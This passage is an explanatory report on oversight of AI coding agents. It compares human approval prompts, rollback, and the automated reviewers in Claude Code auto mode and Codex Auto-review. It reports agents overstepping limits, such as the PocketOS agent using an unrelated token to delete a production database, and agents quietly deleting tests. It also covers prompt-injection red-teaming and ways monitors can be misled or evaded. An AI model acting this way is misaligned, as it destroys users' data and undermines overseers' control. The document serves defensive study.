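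Yan's results also don't show that people review prompts better when they see fewer of them. In a second group, a model allowed eight of the actions automatically and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants approved 46% of the seven, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. A third group set their own rules in advance and saw about 11 prompts on average, but approved 67% of the actions they saw that went too far. The groups differed in more than the number of prompts, and the third group's rules affected which actions they saw, so these figures do not prove that fewer prompts made people less careful. The session also took only about 11 minutes, which may be too short for much fatigue to develop.

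Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied what the approval prompt showed. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into "report.csv", and it then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a person who reads only this request has no reason to refuse.

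Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four versions of the prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
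| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the action's overall effect | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the information they needed. The last version connected facts already in the log, stating for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Its advantage over the log was uncertain. After statistical adjustment, its effect on harmful approvals could have been anything from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of four. For violations that depended on a link across several steps, people approved seven out of 30 with either the log or the last version.

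The better reviews took about twice as long as the quick ones. At these speeds, 100 prompts would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the organised version. People also found both full-history versions more demanding, which could make it harder to sustain the effort through a working day.

Speed and confidence can also be misleading signs of a careful review. Hossain and colleagues cite research by Grunde-McLaughlin and others in which a new display helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but made them more confident when they were wrong. In Yan's study, participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, even though the groups differed considerably in how much overreach they stopped.

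One reason these detection rates differ from Anthropic's 13.6% is that problems were common in the other two studies. Half of the requests were harmful in Hossain and colleagues' study, and seven out of 18 went too far in Yan's, so participants would soon have learned to expect a problem. Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command among what could be dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to a developer's experience. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare. Their volunteers and Yan's participants also had reviewing as their main task, whereas a developer wants to get on with the project.

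In all the studies, people explicitly approved many harmful or unrequested actions, even when they were reviewing only a dozen or so requests and were probably looking for problems. The studies don't provide a single rate at which people detect such actions.

In an experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants used websites designed to manipulate visitors, completing eight tasks themselves and overseeing an agent called Operator on eight more. They approved the agent's actions by letting a playback continue, so doing nothing counted as consent. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load.

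### What careful users get from a prompt

An average detection rate may hide a group of people who check every command and would lose a great deal if the prompts disappeared. The study would have produced the same result whether 13.6% of Anthropic's testers read every command and the rest read none, or each tester had a 13.6% chance of noticing the dangerous one. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the result doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Researchers could find out by planting several dangerous commands over several days and seeing whether the same people caught them.

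In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode, which uses its automated reviewer, is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action by hand. It kept a version of this warning after the tester study, and still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers rely on.

Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners look more closely when an action carries more risk, reaches beyond the task or comes from an agent they don't know well, and that time pressure also affects how much they check. A developer who quickly approves 50 file listings and then stops at a database deletion would have a 98% approval rate but might still be reviewing sensibly. However, this evidence is self-reported, and Anthropic's testers failed at the point where such a developer would have stopped. Salerno and colleagues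 also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

Prompts can also keep users informed, which helps preserve situation awareness. The practitioners in this study understood their agents mainly through what they could see and review, and were less sure about what happened out of view. Someone who sees each command may learn that the agent is working in the wrong folder, even if no single command is dangerous enough to refuse. A running log could provide much of the same information without making the agent wait, but the user would have to choose to read it, and could see a harmful command only as it ran or afterwards.

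T15 reviews under very different conditions from the developer. He knows what he meant to say, so he needs little beyond the sentence on his screen to judge it. He also finds something wrong with almost half of his sentences, so he has a constant reason to check them. A better decoder would weaken that reason. If only one sentence in 200 contained an error, his task would begin to resemble the developer's. He would hear far fewer wrong sentences, but he might miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

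## Correcting an output after it has taken effect

Some errors will get past any review, so what people can still do after the commit point matters. *Reversibility* is how far they can undo an output's effects, which depends on what the output has reached. If a coding agent deletes the "scratch" folder, the developer needs the files back. If it emails the notes to the wrong client, recovering the files doesn't help, because the client has already read them.

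People use the word "undo" for at least four different things:

| Kind of undo | How it works | What it costs | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier state | The system saves copies and puts one of them back | Storage, time spent saving, and any good work done since the copy | Anything outside the copy, such as a message already sent |
| Delaying the commit point | The system accepts a command but waits before carrying it out, as when an email program holds a message for some seconds after "send" | A wait for every output, right or wrong | Errors the user notices after the wait |
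| Compensating action | A second action counteracts the first, such as a refund or a retraction | Nothing in advance, but time and often money when an error occurs | Whatever happened in between, including data that someone has already seen |
| Provisional output | The system shows a result early and keeps revising it | Readers' attention, because the text changes under their eyes | Anything a reader did or believed because of an early version |

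Delaying the commit point feels like undo to someone who presses "send" and then takes the message back, though strictly it isn't, because nothing has happened yet. It works like the countdown at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. How much the delay matters depends on whether anyone is waiting. Ten seconds hardly matter for an email, but adding them before each of T15's sentences would cut his rate from 56 words per minute to about 30.

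Once a listener has heard a sentence, only a compensating action is left, such as "No, I said postponed".

### Captions that change while someone is speaking

Live translation shows the benefits and drawbacks of provisional output most clearly, because researchers have measured them there for years. In *Re-Translation Strategies For Long Form, Simultaneous, Spoken Language Translation*, Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues (2019) tested a system that retranslates the current sentence from the beginning whenever more speech arrives. They illustrate it with a German sentence whose main verb comes last. The screen reads "New Medicines may be ovarian cancer" after 3.5 seconds, before the verb is spoken, and changes to "New Medicines may slow ovarian cancer" at 4.2 seconds.

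*Erasure* measures this kind of revision. It counts the words that the system must delete from the end of the old version to produce the new one. Here it deletes "be ovarian cancer", which is three words, even though two of them come straight back. Dividing all the erased words by the length of the final text gives the normalised erasure:

normalised erasure = words erased along the way ÷ words in the final text

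For this sentence, the result is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. (The researchers count tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

Arivazhagan and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the flicker when translating English TED talks into German. One biases the system towards the wording it has already shown. The other hides the last few words of an unfinished sentence, which are the most likely to change. The table gives quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. Lag is the time from when the speaker says a word until its translation, and everything before it, stops changing.

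| System | Quality (BLEU) | Lag | Words erased per final word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic re-translation | 20.40 | 4.13 seconds | 2.11 |
| Biased towards earlier wording | 20.03 | 3.00 seconds | 0.72 |
| Last ten words hidden | 20.40 | 5.98 seconds | 0.53 |
| Biased, with last five words hidden | 20.17 | 4.11 seconds | 0.12 |

The basic system erased more than two words for every one it kept. Hiding words cut these erasures by three quarters but added almost two seconds of lag. Using both methods together nearly eliminated the flicker and barely changed lag or quality, so most of the revisions must have been needless rewording.

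Live translation loses little quality when a system revises its output somewhat less, but much more when it revises rarely or never. In *Self-Speculative Biased Decoding for Faster Live Translation*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2025) increased an English-to-Chinese system's bias toward keeping its earlier output. Cutting erasure, a measure of how much output is revised, from 1.53 to 1.02 lowered the system's score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, only from 0.882 to 0.880. The score fell to 0.842 at an erasure of 0.57, and to 0.741 when the system never revised anything. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a strongly biased system cannot recover from its own early mistakes. *Re-translation versus Streaming for Simultaneous Translation* (2020) found that allowing a system to revise even fewer than one word in five considerably improved the balance between quality and delay.

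A system that can revise its output may also show its first words sooner. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Delivery Optimization for Streaming Speech-to-Text Translation with Revisions*, compared their revising system with SeamlessStreaming, which never changes text it has shown, on translation from English into five languages. The revising system showed its first text after 2.0 seconds of speech, while SeamlessStreaming took 2.7 seconds. But the revising system's text took longer to settle, with an average lag of 3.1 seconds compared with 2.3. Its translations scored higher, at 31.6 BLEU compared with 26.6, although the two systems use different models, so revision may not explain the whole gap.

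The same experiments show that training a system on a speed measure can lead it to display more text that it later erases. When Wan and colleagues trained a version to get good text onto the screen early, whether or not it stayed there, it erased 4.5 words for each final word (characters for Chinese and Japanese). When they rewarded only text that survived later revisions, it erased 0.94, with about the same final quality.

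On a screen, new words can replace old ones, but a viewer who glanced up at 3.5 seconds and then looked away would still have read that new medicines may be ovarian cancer. The problem is worse if a program acts on the transcript as it arrives, because any provisional word may trigger an action that revising the transcript cannot undo. *Confucius4-R2T2* (2026), which presents a live transcription model, accordingly requires that later output never alter earlier output. For captions that only people read, *Dynamic Masking for Improved Stability in Spoken Language Translation* (2020) leaves the balance between quality, delay and flicker to whoever deploys the system, and holds that only tests with users can settle it.

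### Using the brain's response to an error

When people notice an error, including one made by a machine, their brain activity changes in a characteristic way within a second. Researchers call this response an *error-related potential*. A brain-computer interface (BCI) that detects it can cancel a wrong selection without the user doing anything.

Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder (2012), in *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*, tested the idea with 11 healthy people aged 23 to 31. They wore EEG caps and spelled by watching groups of characters flash one at a time in the middle of a screen. The computer worked out which group they were attending to, then repeated the process for the characters in that group. It displayed each choice for one second. If a second classifier detected an error response, a red X appeared and the selection started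 again.

When this classifier was trained on each person's own spelling, its detection accuracy averaged 89.1%. It cancelled about 5% of correct selections, and nearly 10% for some people. Average speed rose from 1.7 to 2.2 characters per minute. Seven people became faster, two became slower and two stayed the same.

Schmidt and colleagues report an average increase of 49% in spelling speed. This appears to be the mean of each person's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to slow spellers who doubled their speed. The group's average speed rose by about a third. Practice may also have contributed, because this classifier was used only in the later part of each session.

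Error detection stopped helping once the speller chose correctly more than about 95% of the time. Suppose the detector cancels 70% of wrong selections and 5% of correct ones. If 25 selections in 100 are wrong, it cancels 17 or 18 of them and about four correct ones. If only two are wrong, it cancels one or two of them and about five correct ones, so the user spends more time repeating correct selections than the detector saves.

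Training the classifier also required about 300 real selections, or more than an hour at the four per minute that Schmidt and colleagues give for this speller. A version trained on a quicker keyboard task didn't significantly increase speed.

The people who need such a speller may gain less than the volunteers did. *Errare machinale est*, a review of this research, describes a later experiment in which six people with motor disabilities, five of them with ALS, gained 0.37 bits of information per selection from error detection, compared with 0.73 for able-bodied people of similar age. However, another review, *Brain–Computer Interface Spellers*, reports that users were much more frustrated by typing mistakes than by a slow system. That favours automatic cancellation even when it saves no time, provided users don't find a wrongly cancelled letter just as annoying.

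An error detector would have drawbacks for T15's speech BCI, even though the BCI makes enough mistakes for one to seem useful. If it cancelled every sentence in which he noticed a mistake, it would also discard the ones he is content to leave "mostly correct" and make him say them again. It would also have to work while he read a whole sentence, which is harder than recognising one wrong letter. With a streaming voice, it would come too late, as would any other veto.

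### When the listener can ask again

*Conversational repair* is how people ordinarily deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. A listener says "What?" or "Did you mean Tuesday?", and the speaker repeats or corrects the words. It is a compensating action that the listener can start. People need it even without a BCI because speakers often don't say quite what they were trying to say, as Maslen and Rainey note.

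Repair takes little time on average because it is needed only when an error causes confusion. Suppose a listener asks about one in three of T15's faulty sentences, and the question and answer together take 15 seconds. Repair then averages five seconds per faulty sentence, compared with about a minute on his correction screens. His habit of letting small errors pass in conversation therefore makes sense for the time it saves, as well as the effort.

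The listener has to notice that something is wrong, though. An obviously garbled request will prompt a question, but a listener who hears "do call him today" has no reason to suspect that the user meant "do not call him today".

The listener can confirm an important instruction by asking, "You want me to call him today?" This takes a few seconds and checks what the listener understood, which T15's own review of the text cannot do. It only works if someone is present and willing to ask. With email, no one can interrupt, and the reader may write back only after acting on the mistake.

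### Letting an agent act, then checking the result

Developers often find it easier to judge what a command did than to predict what it will do. Once "python3 setup.py" has run, for example, they can inspect the files it changed. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for checking an agent's actions after execution, provided the user can undo them or knows in advance that the damage will be limited. The paper compares this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but accepts that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

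The software can undo an action in two ways. In the first, a language model writes a reverse command for each action, such as deleting a Slack message the agent has just posted. This adds little overhead, but the reverse command may be wrong, so for files and databases the software first tries the original command and its reverse in an isolated test environment. The second way relies on existing tools. A database can hold a change open until the user commits it or rolls it back, and the version control program Git can restore files. This gives firmer guarantees but runs more slowly, and other people may have to wait for the database while a change is open.

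Some actions have no reverse command. For these, Patil and colleagues propose *damage confinement*, which means limiting in advance what the agent can affect. A user who worries about misdirected email could let the agent read messages but not send them. Restricting access in this way also reduces the number of tasks the agent can do.

More recent work has measured how much rollback helps. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint each time the agent's language model makes a decision. The checkpoint contains the files in the agent's workspace and the agent's *context*, the text the model is working from. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and return to it with a note about what went wrong.

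In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue files, including six deliberately malformed ones it was supposed to leave unchanged. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting and overwrote all six. An agent that could only continue from that point made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the originals each time but lost its library repairs, and failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the cataloguing step, kept the repairs, and finished the task.

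Rewinding raised the success rate of agents running GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8% across 82 engineering tasks. Zhuang and colleagues also continued each of 50 failed runs with and without rewinding. Agents that tried again from where they were completed 8% of these runs. Agents that could rewind completed 30%, so 35 of the 50 still failed even with good checkpoints.

Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. Rewinding the agent's context without restoring its files reduced the success rate to 43.9%, well below the rate with no rewinding. The agent was then working from a record that no longer matched its files.

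These rates apply to errors that had already been pointed out, because an automatic checker told the agent after each submission which requirement it had failed. A developer whose agent deleted a test it considered out of date, without saying so, would get no such message. The checkpoints also cover only the workspace folder, and Zhuang and colleagues state that AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services.

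Because of that limit, restoring a checkpoint can cause new errors. Suppose an agent orders a replacement part and then rewinds to a checkpoint from before the order. Its files and context now show no order, so it may place a second one. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined five agent frameworks and found recurring failures of this general kind, in which a faithfully restored checkpoint no longer matches what has happened outside it. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) argues that the choice of checkpoint needs its own evaluation, because the latest saved state may be one that the system should already have ruled out.

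*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback for outside effects as returning to a checkpoint and taking a compensating action for everything the agent has already committed. In the example, the agent would restore its files and cancel the order. Few systems can do this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it found and says undoing outside effects, such as payments and deletions, is rarer still.

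### The PocketOS database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database that its customers were using. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while he was still dealing with it. Railway, the hosting company, later confirmed the deletion.

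According to Crane, the agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was working on a routine task in the staging environment, which is used for testing. When it ran into a problem with its credentials, it decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave access to everything else. The agent sent a single request, and the deletion took nine seconds.

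Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they appeared to be lost with it. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway recovered the data within days. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS got everything back. Tom's Hardware also covered the recovery. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Early reports of a permanent loss, including Crane's, were therefore too pessimistic. Still, the recovery couldn't undo Saturday's disruption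 to the rental firms, and PocketOS would have had to merge the recovered records with whatever the firms had entered in the meantime.

A delayed commit point would have prevented almost all of this. Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a person deleted through the website, but it carried out a program's deletion request immediately. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would probably have been enough.

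Railway already knew that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made on its website. Another customer had lost a volume through the same route as PocketOS on 13 April, and an employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was permanent because the delay didn't cover it. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to requests from programs and to the backups.

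Damage confinement would also have helped, because a token that could only change web domains could not have deleted a volume. Crane writes that Railway offered no such limits. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens did exist, at least for single projects, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious.

The new delay protects against deletion of the volume but not against commands run inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later Railway user, docrocket-mad, asked for help after a command had deleted the contents but left the volume in place. There was no pending deletion to cancel, and the first reply was that Railway could do nothing without a backup. To recover from that kind of error, the user needs an earlier copy stored somewhere the command cannot reach.

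A 48-hour delay also has drawbacks. The host has to store unwanted data for two more days, and someone who deletes a file because it contains a patient's medical records may want it gone immediately. But people rarely have to wait for a deletion to finish before continuing their work, so a delay that would be intolerable before a spoken sentence causes very little trouble here.

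## Automated checks in place of the user's approval

Backups and delayed deletions limit the harm from a command that nobody stopped. A developer can also have a second model check each command before it runs, which avoids waiting for the user to approve it. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Anthropic has published its design and error rates, and outside researchers have tested it.

### How auto mode decides

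Auto mode checks each action in a fixed order. It applies the user's own rules first, so a developer can still forbid a command or require a prompt for it. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder without further review, with a few exceptions, such as changes to protected files. Anthropic lets project edits through because developers can inspect them later in version control. Almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewing model. Auto mode also suspends any rule broad enough to bypass this review, such as one that allows any Python command.

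The reviewing model first acts as a fast filter that outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the model processes the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so few wait for the slower reasoning.

The reviewing model receives mainly the user's messages and the agent's commands. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive but mistaken argument can't sway the decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. When Anthropic put both back, the reviewing model got worse at catching *overeager* actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. But without this material, the reviewing model can't always tell where a detail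 came from. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the agent may have looked the name up or invented it.

If the agent tries to delete the "scratch" folder with a shell command, the command goes to the reviewing model because it doesn't count as an edit. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also checks version control before such a command and reports to the reviewing model whether the project contains unrecorded work. The default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Auto mode should therefore stop the deletion, unless the model wrongly treats "tidy up the project", or the developer's approval of the plan, as permission.

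After a block, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. It might leave the folder alone and go on to repair the tests. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. A wrong refusal therefore usually means one retry, whereas an unanswered prompt could hold up an overnight run until morning.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

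In March 2026, Anthropic reported test results for the fast filter alone and for the whole system, which adds the reasoning step. The tests used 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it should not go.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
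| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter and reasoning step | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step checks only actions that the fast filter has blocked, so it can release those actions but cannot stop any that the filter allowed. Most of the actions it releases are harmless, but some are not.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare overeager actions are. If they make up 10 of every 10,000 actions, the fast filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one overeager action. Adding the reasoning step would cut the number of harmless actions blocked to about 40 but raise the number of misses to one or two. The share of blocks that are justified would also rise from about one in 90 to one in six, which matters because people learn to dismiss warnings that are usually wrong.

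The extra missed action could still delete a database. The 17% is nine of 52 cases, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The test therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the model's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

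### Comparing flagged sessions

In a comparison from August 2026, Anthropic measured harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database counts as a 7 for severity.

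Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures don't show that auto mode caused the difference, because Anthropic didn't assign people to a mode at random. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more opportunities to cause harm.

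Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer when it isn't. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic reports neither the number of sessions nor the share it flagged, so readers cannot rule this out. A randomised trial that counted harm across all sessions would avoid both problems.

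### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on limiting what the agent can reach. It normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit the project folder and run local commands but cannot use the network. Anything within these limits runs without review. The agent must ask for approval to go beyond them, and since April 2026 users have been able to let a second agent answer. The feature's documentation, *Auto-review*, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits.

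*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

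Unlike Claude Code's reviewing model, Codex's reviewing agent receives the results of earlier commands, and it can look up missing information without changing anything. This gives it more information to judge by but also exposes it to more text that an attacker might have written. Codex ends the current turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one more attempt, but the reviewing agent checks it again and may still refuse.

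OpenAI reports that Auto-review accepted 99.1% of the requests its own staff had approved in their sessions and refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. The acceptance rate measures agreement with people who may have approved by reflex. The refusal rate can't be compared directly with the 83% implied by Anthropic's miss rate, because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic used real ones.

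Codex could delete the "scratch" folder in the sandbox without any review because the folder is inside the project, whereas auto mode would send the same command to its reviewing model. The sandbox gives firmer protection against actions that need the network, such as the PocketOS agent's request to delete a storage volume. It holds them back whether or not any model recognises the danger, although the reviewing agent could then approve them by mistake.

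Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes misled the reviewing agent into approving commands. They also caution against relying on the agent to catch a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

### What outside researchers found

Independent tests of auto mode give much worse results than Anthropic's, partly because researchers designed them to be difficult. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, many of them vague about what they covered. For instance, a user might ask the agent to cancel some old jobs on a shared computer cluster where other people had jobs with similar names.

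The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of these through (81%), including 51 file edits, which it doesn't review. The reviewing model allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it reviewed (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 legitimate ones (32%). Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely to only 32.8%, from 29.7% without permission checks.

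The unreviewed edits show a weakness in the design. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored data, it often edited the file that kept track of the data instead. Version control can restore such a file, but that may be too late if another program has already acted on the change.

Ji and colleagues say their 81% should not be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. They also tested an early version, and Anthropic has since given the reviewing model more rules and information about the project. Still, people do make vague requests, and that is when they most need a good reviewer.

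In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested automated reviewers on commands that don't show what they will do, such as "python3 setup.py". Programmers often run a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles the project. The command follows instructions stored in the project, so in one project it deletes only files that the computer can recreate, while in another it also deletes the source code.

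Auto mode's instructions partly deal with this problem. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the reviewing model is supposed to judge what the program does, since its text is among the agent's actions. But if the program was already in the project, Claude Code removes its contents from the material it gives the reviewing model.

Wu and colleagues' alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment with no network access and gives the reviewing model a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason. The table shows how often tasks ended in harm, first in a general set of 682 tasks and then in 102 tasks with the harmful behaviour hidden inside a program.

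| | General tasks | Hidden harm |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper used in place of auto mode's reviewer | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Wu and colleagues used an agent from the Chinese developer Z.ai and an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so these are not error rates for the product that Anthropic sells. They also ran the version without approval in different software. The comparison between the last two rows is fairer, because only the method of review changed. It suggests that the reviewing model missed hidden harm mostly for lack of information. When Wu and colleagues withheld the report in a related test, their own reviewer blocked 62% of harmless commands that looked the same as harmful ones, compared with 1% when it had the report.

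Caper takes a median of 3.2 seconds to make a decision, far less than most people would need to investigate a program. But it can't safely try out a command whose effects lie outside the isolated environment, such as a payment, and a program might behave differently the next time it runs. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the hidden-harm tasks, so others would need to repeat the result. Wu and colleagues left out Codex's Auto-review because it reviews nothing inside Codex's sandbox, where most of the harm in their tests would have occurred.

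Anthropic also commissioned two security tests. In the first, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted artificial attacks in records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewing model, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

In the second, Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in content they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Almost all of the Claude models' resistance came from the models themselves rather than auto mode, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when they ran without it. Auto-review made more of a difference, since 19.03% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI has released a new version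 of Auto-review since the test, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the result.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he wants more independent confirmation that it resists hidden instructions, and doubts that any version of it could stop some attacks that work through malicious software packages. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

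### Whether a model should approve on the user's behalf

The case for delegation rests largely on how users respond to constant approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues and Anthropic both argue that users switch off the checks or write rules that allow almost anything. For those users, an automated reviewer that catches most overeager actions is a clear improvement. It also doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's tester study it blocked far more of the planted commands than people did.

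One reason to separate the reviewer from the agent is that the agent is trying to finish a task and may treat a permission limit as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead.

A very careful user would give up some safety by using auto mode to save time. Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", which is a sensible standard for a setting that most people will leave unchanged. But if an agent attempts 20 overeager actions in a year, a developer who catches 95% of them would miss one, while auto mode, at the March rate, would miss three or four. However, feeling in control, as Yan's participants did, doesn't show that a user is this careful.

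Even a very capable reviewing model has to infer what the user authorised, whereas the developer can remember that the notes in "scratch" matter. Auto mode requires specific permission to reduce this guesswork. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user has to name the branch to lift a block on force-pushing, so "you can force-push" is not enough. If the user tells the agent "don't push", the reviewing model blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code does not save that instruction as a rule, so it can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Summer Yue says her agent lost its instruction to wait in this way. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends writing a rule that denies the action.

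An automated check has even less to compare against in a speech BCI. A reviewing model can compare an agent's command with a written request, but the only record of what T15 meant is the brain signal that the decoder has already processed.

Delegation also leaves the user knowing less about the work. Claude Code notifies the user when it blocks an action, but the actions it approves run without a pause. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep going instead of asking clarifying questions that might expose a misunderstanding early. After repeated blocks, Claude Code prompts the user about an action the reviewing model has just refused, and the user may have been away for an hour. Approving that action switches auto mode back on.

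Some users still watch the agent when approval is automatic. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have replaced routine approvals with more selective supervision. But interruption counts don't show whether they stepped in before any harm was done, and reviewing the finished code may not show this either, because an action can have effects that don't appear in the code.

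The reviewer and the agent may also make the same mistakes. By default, one Claude model reviews another, and if both take "clean up old branches" to include a colleague's branches, the review won't catch the error. Hiding the agent's explanations prevents it from persuading the reviewer but doesn't correct a misreading they share. None of these tests measured how far the two models' errors overlap. Using a model from another company might reduce the overlap, but it would not supply missing information. In Wu and colleagues' test, the agent and the reviewer came from different developers, and the reviewer still missed most of the hidden harm.

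### From option to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an option on Team plans, where administrators had to approve it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 14 August, Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude through cloud providers still had to turn it on.

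The default has since spread to every plan and provider for work in a terminal or the VS Code editor, with some exceptions. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode. Unattended runs do too. In those runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

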